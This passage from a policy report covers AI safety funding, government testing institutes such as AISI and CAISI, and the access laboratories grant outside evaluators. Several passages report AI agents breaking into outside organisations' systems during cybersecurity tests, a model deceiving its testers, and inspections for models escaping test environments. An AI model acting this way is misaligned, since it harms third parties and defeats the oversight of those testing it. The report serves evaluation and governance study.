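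Open Philanthropy soon became the field's largest funder. In 2017 it promised $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and received a seat on its board. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025, but most of its money still comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the field seemed to have found a second large donor. The FTX Future Fund launched that February with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange. By September it had committed about $160 million across causes including AI safety and pandemic prevention. FTX ran out of money in November. The fund's staff resigned on the 10th, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

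After FTX went bankrupt, some grantees never received money they had been counting on, and others had to consider returning grants they had already received, because FTX's creditors had a claim on gifts made shortly before the bankruptcy. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several organisations, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It worked on many causes, so only part of this loss fell on AI safety. The Alignment Research Center, which tested early frontier models, said it would return a $1.25 million grant.

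Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost FTX money to apply to it instead. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023) found that FTX's collapse had left a significant gap, which AI companies and universities were only beginning to fill, and that Open Philanthropy remained the dominant funder. Losing its second donor had made the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

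The collapse of the Future Fund was a budget shock rather than donor fatigue, but the fund never recovered, as a government usually does after a banking crisis. Grants from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money, fell steadily after 2022, according to *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025). The update suggests that these funders were cutting global health funding to pay for AI and other long-term causes. If so, AI safety gained from the shift in donors' priorities.

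### Who pays now

Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, quotes an estimate that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The 2023 estimate came from an outsider and may have counted fewer kinds of work, so these figures probably exaggerate the jump in 2024.

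The table adds other funders from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant-making platform Manifund updated on 1 November. Sums are in millions of dollars, and a dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 46 | 168 | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | – | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | – | 60 | 200 |
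| Macroscopic | – | – | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | – | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 33 | 41 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | – | – | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | – | – | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | – | – | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | – | – | 7 | 33 |

Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the money expected in 2026. The 2025 share is based on $409 million from Coefficient, which includes a fund for other catastrophic risks. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, the share is 69%.

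The 2026 figures are much less certain. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Without its $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62%. A summer edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* had expected $350 million from Longview and only $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some totals also include other causes. For example, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86% of that fund's 2025 grants went to AI.

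Coefficient's figures are for commitments, some of which cover several years. For example, it announced a three-year grant of $68 million to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient for October 2026, one-third of that sum. Actual spending in 2026 may therefore be well below $1 billion.

Some of the funders also share a donor, Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million in its main 2026 round. He also planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a newer fund. Together with Coefficient's grants, these gifts bring his share of the 2026 total to about 56%.

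The listed funders expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, and money from outside Coefficient is growing faster than Coefficient's own, so the field does not appear to be suffering from donor fatigue. A few funders have cut back. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. A fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, appears to be winding down after distributing most of its $10 million. These losses are small compared with the new money, but if Moskovitz and Tuna halved their giving, the field would lose about $500 million a year, more than the next two funders combined expect to give.

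### Why funders say no

The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, drafted legislation and lobbied Congress for binding safety rules. After its main donors declined to keep funding it, its executive director wrote publicly that they had told him other opportunities seemed more valuable, but that he never learned what criteria they had used. He had previously helped distribute money for homelessness services, where independent judges scored every application against published criteria. He could find nobody on the staff of five large AI safety funders who had made grants at a mainstream foundation.

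He also thought the funders preferred research because many of their staff had research backgrounds. By his count, the United States had three AI policy researchers for every advocate, and he argued that good proposals were going to waste because nobody was trying to get them through Congress. His count depends on how he classified people, and he had an obvious interest in the result.

The funders' side is less well documented. At least one funder told the director that it estimated how much good a group's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. If one group promotes a law worth 100 units of benefit with a 1% chance of passing, and another promotes a law worth 10 units with a 20% chance, the second group looks twice as good. But the first group is better if its law's chance is really 3%, and nobody can reliably tell 1% from 3%. The director believed that his group's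 laws were unlikely to pass but would do far more good than its rivals'. A funder could agree with him about the danger and the remedy and still prefer a rival group.

The funders may also have lost confidence when a co-founder left in spring 2024, less than a year after the group began, after finding political change harder than he expected. The director came to believe that the departure was the main reason for their decision, and that they had given it too much weight.

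His demand for written criteria is reasonable, because applicants would at least know what a funder wants. The criteria would not solve the problem of judging results, which is harder in AI policy than in malaria control.

Funders sometimes turn down AI safety work for reasons that have little to do with its merit. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that some conservative groups might do useful policy work and still be a poor fit for Good Ventures. It says a policy group's influence depends partly on who pays for it, so a right-wing group benefits from right-wing donors and a European one from European donors. The outgoing managers of the Long-Term Future Fund partly blamed its closure on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work.

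Funders also worry about being associated with what their grantees say. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because it found the recipient's public statements objectionable. The company that runs its grant rounds will not recommend work likely to inflame public debate about AI, and has asked a panel of outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. Any donor may reasonably set such limits, but when one donor provides more than half the money, its limits strongly affect which arguments about AI people can make and still get funded.

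### The search for more donors

In October 2025, Coefficient appealed for more funders, saying it could usually recommend projects to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as the next ones Good Ventures would fund. Coefficient advises donors, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible if Good Ventures turns down good projects for reasons other than merit. Many grantees also want less than half their income to come from a single source, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept about one more from Good Ventures.

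Coefficient also wanted donors who would correct its mistakes. It admitted it had been slow to see that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been funding some of that research in the meantime.

FAR.AI, a research group that tests models and runs workshops, has had some success in finding several donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Frontier Model Forum's fund, but does not give the amount each promised. The five are not all independent sources, because the Georgetown centre has itself received money from Coefficient and laboratories support the Forum. Even so, FAR.AI's funding is probably more secure than that of a group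 with one funder.

The next wave of funding may come from wealth created by the AI laboratories themselves. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Coefficient is preparing for a large increase in donations but says it is unclear how much will arrive or when. It is giving grantees more now so that they can grow large enough to use the new money well.

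Funders may currently be shorter of staff than of money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient, forecasts that Coefficient will move about $1 billion from Good Ventures into AI grants in 2026. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI grant teams, or about $23 million per person. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the one who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. This process helps good projects start quickly but leaves fewer people to spot bad ones.

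### Conflicts of interest

Several of the main funders were also early investors in the AI laboratory Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large investment round in 2021. The other investors included Moskovitz, Macroscopic (under an earlier name) and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-founded Schmidt Sciences. They may have invested partly to support a company that promised to take safety seriously, but a donor who profits when Anthropic grows has some reason to prefer safety work that does not slow that growth.

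According to Manifund, Coefficient announced in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures would, by default, keep no stake in the for-profit AI companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that their AI policy grants do not affect their own wealth. Astralis goes further by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. If other funders adopted that rule, they would have to turn down much of the new wealth Coefficient hopes to attract.

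These ties became an issue for the UN Scientific Panel. The General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to support the panel within existing resources. According to a United Nations transcript, a journalist pointed out that there were none, and Guterres replied that he was sure he would find funding. He also promised that members would be independent of any government, company or institution.

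In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) reported that the panel's funding had come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy. The panel did not publish the amounts, any conditions attached to them or its members' financial interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence that donors controlled the panel. They recommended pooled funding and a committee to handle conflicts of interest. Other scientific bodies already have rules on such conflicts. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests, while the UN's climate panel has a committee review them in confidence.

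In September, the British newspaper Byline Times published a more serious allegation. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. No other news organisation appears to have confirmed this independently, and a conflict of interest does not prove that a donor changed any of the panel's findings.

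At least one of the panel's ties to donors is easy to verify. The United Nations' *Panel Members* describes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer AI. LawZero's first donors in 2025 included Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. Bengio had been warning about advanced AI for years before that, so there is no reason to think the money formed his views. The field has so few donors that a panel excluding everyone they support would lose many of its best-qualified members. It would be easier to publish the ties and let readers judge them.

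### Paying for work across borders

Most of the largest funders are American, as are many of the groups they support. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, another post about Coefficient's work, lists policy work in "many important but currently neglected countries" among the field's gaps. It attributes the gaps more to a shortage of promising applications than to a shortage of money. Some funds' eligibility rules worsen the geographic concentration. A new $5 million safety fund from Mercor, an AI data company, accepts only applicants based in the United States or Britain.

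Astralis is the main exception. It supports work in Europe and Asia, including China, and expects to raise about $100 million in 2026, or 5% of the total in the table. The German investor Jan Beckers has also promised €50 million over three to seven years, with no restriction on where applicants live.

Philanthropists have begun to support public testing bodies too. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research to develop tests of AI manipulation for the European Union's AI Office. Another $100,000 went to a British think tank for polling and media work to keep the UK government from weakening the country's position on AI safety, including its testing institute.

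Others want philanthropists to start an international body themselves. In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) argued that governments might take decades to agree on one, while foundations could hire experts and begin at once. The body would develop standards, publish what it learned and help governments coordinate their rules. They estimated that American foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. Deb was then a managing director at Omidyar Network, whose fund later helped pay for the UN panel.

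The monitoring body proposed in *Signals in the Noise* would also rely on philanthropy. It would have to be independent of the laboratories, but several of the donors best able to pay for it have invested in one. A private body could start work quickly, but without legal power to demand information, it might learn only what laboratories chose to share.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections in which frontier laboratories examine one another, under independent supervision, for dangers such as a model escaping its test environment. Jaan Tallinn has promised at least $5 million. The prize may cover the cost of an inspection, but it is small compared with a leading laboratory's revenue, so it is unlikely to persuade a laboratory that fears exposing its secrets to a competitor.

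## Government testing institutes and their budgets, 2023–2026

While philanthropists were building up AI safety research, no government had an office for testing frontier models until November 2023. That month, Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turned a temporary task force into the institute now called AISI. The United States announced its own institute, now CAISI, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed in 2024. That year the European Commission set up an AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act.

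The institutes test frontier models, often before release, and tell the developer what they find. They also design new tests and advise their governments. Most depend on laboratories to grant access voluntarily. AISI and CAISI, for example, cannot require a laboratory to hand over a model or fix one. The exception is the EU AI Office, which since August 2026 has been able to demand documents and access to general-purpose models, and to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

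| Body | Money | How far ahead | Can it compel a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Its department's running costs have a settlement to 2028–29 | No |
| CAISI (US) | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million from a loan | Stopgap law to 11 December 2026 | No |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | The EU's current budget period ends in 2027 | Yes |
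| Canada | C$50 million, announced in 2024 | Five years | No |
| Singapore | S$50 million for its host, a university research centre, announced in 2022 | Fixed research grant | No |
| Japan | Part of the budget of a state information technology agency | One year | No |
| South Korea | Part of the budget of a state research institute | One year | No |

The Canadian and Singaporean sums are opening allocations, so current spending may differ. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on promoting AI or on other parts of the law, so it is hard to compare with a testing institute.

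### CAISI's money

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress's instructions for the 2026 budget, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gave NIST at least $55 million for its AI work and allowed up to $10 million of that for CAISI. They guaranteed no minimum for CAISI, the office that tests frontier models.

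CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies replace old computer systems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts half of the loan as income and puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million. That figure may be too high, because CAISI may have to repay the loan. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that since May 2025 the fund has prioritised projects that repay their loans in full, although it may accept less for urgent cybersecurity and modernisation work. If CAISI had to repay everything, it would owe about as much as its present annual budget excluding the loan.

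Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, sponsored H.R. 9363, a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but then withdrew the amendment. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the full House.

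A House rule may also explain why Obernolte did not press for a vote on his amendment. Transformer's sources said that the rule bars a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, currently $20 million for CAISI, and that it stopped larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. This conflicts with Roll Call and FedScoop, which both report that Obernolte offered his amendment. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, supported a higher figure but did not want the funding level to "undermine future progress on the bill".

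The committee still seemed interested in CAISI. Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million. Obernolte repeated the figure at a hearing in July, where Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". Kratsios said it was hard to recruit expert testers because they could earn far more at a private company.

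H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million for CAISI, but a separate appropriations bill would have to provide the money. In May, House appropriators proposed about $1 billion for NIST in fiscal 2027, a cut of $160 million, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). Senators published their draft on 12 November. The summary, Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for CAISI. These totals are a poor guide to CAISI's prospects because its $10 million is less than 1% of either, so appropriators could double its budget while cutting NIST's, or cut it while increasing NIST's.

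Congress had passed none of its regular budget bills when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October. A stopgap law funds military construction until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). Stopgap laws usually fund most agencies this way, so CAISI is probably still spending about $10 million a year. By mid-November, the chair of the Senate committee had not announced whether the committee would meet to debate its drafts.

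The midterm elections in November gave Democrats, Lofgren's party, control of both chambers from January 2027. They will then run the science committee, which may help CAISI. But bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress meets, so supporters of H.R. 9363 would have to introduce it again.

### CAISI's authority

CAISI has lost more authority than money. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the institute's name and made it the government's main contact with AI companies for voluntary testing. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as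 CAISI Director*).

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed details of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Two people told Transformer that the testing continued.

The government made little use of CAISI's test results. CAISI had apparently tested one of two Anthropic models a few days before the government restricted their export, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on that model's abilities. Transformer concludes that the decision depended far more on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders than on CAISI's findings. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so one would expect it to favour a stronger CAISI, but its account of the leadership changes and the halt to publication broadly matches the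 Associated Press's.

The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November, reports that the center has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI), and still has no permanent head. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings that AI companies dislike. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money.

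These changes are consistent with a government that wants the testing done but also wants to control the results. If the White House had lost interest, it would have had little reason to remove a director within days or to ask the staff to report to it. Flat funding does not explain the changes either, since a centre with $10 million can still publish some reports, though fewer than one with $100 million.

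The administration's decision to stop the reports could be political resistance or ordinary control of a government office, depending on its reasons. It may have been concerned about security, because a detailed account of a model's weaknesses might help an attacker, but CAISI could have published a summary without those details. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August.

Flat funding, lost authority and lost interest need different remedies. A larger budget would let CAISI hire more testers but would not give it the authority to publish their findings. H.R. 9363 would make CAISI harder to abolish and calls for a study of whether to move it out of NIST and give it more powers. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. In any department,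 CAISI's director would still need some protection from sudden dismissal.

### AISI's position in Britain

Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The ratios differ largely because Transformer includes the loan in CAISI's funding, for a total of $15 million, while the Associated Press excludes it and uses $10 million. Both ratios imply that AISI's annual budget is roughly $80–90 million, which is about what £66 million is worth at recent exchange rates.

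The United States has a much larger economy than Britain and most of the leading laboratories, yet it spends far less on government testing. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory predicts the opposite for the largest member of a group. The private benefits of testing may explain the difference better. Britain has fewer leading laboratories, so AISI gives the British government early knowledge of foreign models and some influence over the companies that make them. The American government already has other ways to influence those companies, including export controls and contracts.

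A Conservative government founded AISI, and the Labour government elected in July 2024 kept it. In February 2025 ministers replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. Critics could reasonably see this as a narrower remit, but it also gave the institute a purpose that defence and interior ministries share, which may have made it easier to fund.

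AISI has no more legal power over laboratories than CAISI, but it has closer ties to its government. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and British regulators draw on its findings.

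AISI's results are also easier to see. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is some evidence that AISI does more useful testing, although CAISI may have reported problems privately or looked for different ones.

AISI's funding is more predictable than CAISI's. Its parent science and technology department has a settlement for running costs until 2028–29, so it can offer testers some job security. However, the settlement is for the department as a whole, and ministers could move money from AISI to another programme. No law specifically protects AISI either, so its stronger position depends mainly on ministers continuing to find it useful.

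### Did alarm raise budgets?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role later that month.

Obernolte told the hearing the next day that the attack "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission". But he had already proposed $100 million a year before the attack, in June, and he kept to that figure afterward. By August, OpenAI had also asked policymakers for more money and support for CAISI. In November, the Associated Press still reported CAISI's annual allocation as $10 million.

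The attack therefore seems to have strengthened existing arguments without quickly increasing funding. This is a weak test of whether alarm raises budgets, because Congress had already fixed the budget for fiscal 2026 and was months behind with the next one. Still, Congress can act outside the normal timetable, as it did with its emergency package after Ebola. The attack on Hugging Face frightened the public much less than an epidemic would, and a more harmful incident might have a different effect.

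Political attention grew after the summer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports the formation of a bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to investigate AI failures as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This does not measure support for testing, since many people object to data centres because of their electricity use or effect on the neighbourhood.

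Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who spoke to Transformer before the attack became public, expected long periods of little legislation, with bursts of it after frightening events. If he is right, CAISI may yet receive a large budget increase. The fate of the Ebola package suggests that CAISI's supporters should then ask for a permanent budget line. CAISI's loan is temporary too. It can pay a tester for two years, but a specialist deciding whether to leave a private company will want to know whether the job will still be funded after that.

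### The international network and the safety report

The institutes also test models together and compare methods. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to form a network, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were the EU and nine countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya. At the end of 2025 members dropped "safety" from the name, as Britain and the United States had done with their own institutes, and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

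The network has no treaty and no assessed contributions. Members pay for their own staff and tests, so the network's capacity depends on their domestic budgets. At the San Francisco meeting, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, as separate commitments rather than a common fund. A country with a poorly funded institute can attend meetings and use shared methods, but it cannot count on the network to pay its testers.

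This arrangement has helped the network avoid some of the problems of a UN body. The network does not need a yearly payment from the United States, which rejects UN governance of AI, and no member can block the others' work by withholding dues. But if one member does less, nobody has to make up the difference. If CAISI stops sharing results, the other institutes may lose access to tests of American models even if their own budgets grow.

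Countries at the Bletchley summit also supported a shared scientific assessment, which became the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned it and pays for its secretariat at AISI. Dozens of experts contribute their time, and governments can back the report without promising to fund it. Britain is therefore like Big Atlantis, the country in Olson and Zeckhauser's model that pays for the shared good alone.

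Britain has been able to organise the report quickly because it is the only funder and did not first have to negotiate what each country would pay. But if AISI had to choose between its own tests and the report's secretariat, it would have good reason to protect the tests, which give British ministers information that other governments may not have. The other governments that back the report could then lose it even if none of them had tired of it or objected to its findings.

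## Why AI laboratories guard control of their models, 2023–2026

AISI, CAISI and private evaluators can test a frontier model only if its developer agrees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that they often get "black-box" access, meaning they send the model questions and read its answers much as a customer would. Laboratories began offering more access in the autumn of 2026, but they still choose the evaluators and set most of the terms.

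### What an evaluator needs

| Need | What it allows | Main cost to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Deep access to the model | Finding abilities that ordinary questions would miss | Leaks of the model's design, or of its weights |
| Time before release | Fixing a problem before the public can use the model | Delay while competitors release theirs |
| Safeguards switched off | Measuring what someone could do after defeating the safeguards | Misuse, and liability if a test harms outsiders |
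| Internal records and interviews | Checking whether the company follows its own rules | Lost trade secrets and staff time |
| Power to publish | Letting others judge the risk | Embarrassment, and evidence for lawsuits |

Limited access restricted the Alignment Research Center's testing of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the Center's view that nobody could reliably judge the model's dangerous abilities until the Center had tested the final version and done its own fine-tuning (extra training that can bring out hidden abilities). The Center's testing team later became METR, a non-profit that now evaluates models from most of the leading laboratories.

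Testing models without the usual restrictions can do damage. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had reached the internet during security tests and broken into the systems of three organisations. The tests involved an outside company's evaluation environment, so it may be hard to decide who should compensate the victims of such an accident.

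Internal records let an evaluator check a company's reasoning as well as its model. METR says Anthropic gave it unredacted documents, written answers and interviews with key staff for its review of a 2025 risk report by the company. Such reviews can embarrass the company. In May, METR (2026) announced that part of a later Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too small a sample.

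Written evaluations may also create legal risks. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A company facing such a suit has reason to be careful about what evaluators write down.

### Are the laboratories' reasons convincing?

Laboratories fear that evaluators working in their offices will take trade secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that people who review several companies may pass on know-how inadvertently. Laboratories and evaluators have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, which might make staff less candid, and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories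 at once, which would make it harder to compare companies.

Some trade secrets are also evidence about safety. Details of a model's training may be very valuable to a competitor and also explain why the model deceives its testers. American negotiators raised a similar problem about vaccine plants when they rejected biological weapons inspections in 2001.

A company can protect a secret by removing it from a report, without controlling the report's conclusions. Two people told Reuters that, as of 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text. Ten days later, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that gave the company no veto over publication. If the two people were right, Anthropic had asked for more control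 than it needed to protect its secrets.

The need to keep weights secure is a good reason not to send a copy of a model to every government that wants to test it. It is a weaker reason to refuse evaluators who work at the laboratory on its own computers, as METR does at Anthropic. These evaluators might still learn how to get around the laboratory's security, but background checks and limits on what they can copy would reduce that risk.

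Laboratories can also point out that evaluators may not be good enough at their job. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford researcher Anka Reuel called attempts to test systems of several interacting models "a mess". Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, admitted that he and his colleagues lacked good ways to understand groups of AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which often missed details or were overconfident.

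Some of these weaknesses came from the terms on which the investigators worked. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Outside evaluators have also found problems that laboratories missed. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. The laboratories' own testers rely on much the same immature science, so its weakness is a better reason to be cautious about releasing models than to keep outsiders away.

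Laboratories cite competition as a reason to guard control of their models, and they also have a commercial interest in competing. A laboratory that holds back a model for an extra month of tests may lose customers to one that does not. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objected that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argued that the industry should not police itself even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

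Openness can also help a laboratory recruit. Amodei says that when candidates chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies usually became more interested in the practice. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, suggests that some candidates may have named a practice mainly to please Anthropic. If Amodei is right, though, easier recruitment may partly offset the drawbacks of letting evaluators in.

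### From voluntary tests to state laws

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test models before release, partly with outside experts. The promise set no minimum access for those experts and no penalty for breaking it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024.

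In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers. Another company said it had used outside organisations but preferred not to name them, so readers cannot check those testers' records or conflicts of interest.

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic criticised an early version, but after it was amended, the company told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

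OpenAI argued that Congress, not individual states, should regulate frontier models. The concern is reasonable, since a company could face 50 different reporting forms and several definitions of a dangerous model. But a company mainly worried about inconsistency should accept one demanding national law. Cancelling state laws before Congress passes a replacement would remove the inconsistency by leaving companies with almost no rules.

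The campaign for pre-emption, the cancelling of state laws, attracted a lot of money in 2025. A political committee called Leading the Future launched that August with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own committees. These sums show the donors' interest but don't establish that they have influence. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* pointed out that supporters of pre-emption had failed to win even 50 votes in the Senate, and that there was little evidence that a similar committee funded by the cryptocurrency industry had changed election results.

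The laboratories disagree about state laws. In November 2026 Amodei published five elements he thought any AI law should contain, and opposed broad pre-emption. His company, Anthropic, had already called for government powers to intervene when a model poses a significant risk. Supporting such a law is consistent with Anthropic's commercial interest, because it would bind competitors too.

Anthropic has been less willing to restrain itself alone. In February 2026 it removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A company that stops by itself gives up revenue and perhaps its place among the leaders, while others may continue to create the same danger. But every laboratory can use this reasoning to justify carrying on, and outsiders lost a promise they could have used to hold Anthropic to account.

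Laboratories were meanwhile giving evaluators more access. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had tested each other's public models with some safeguards relaxed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Six months later Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR found that, apart from stated exceptions, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions.

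### The offer of embedded evaluators

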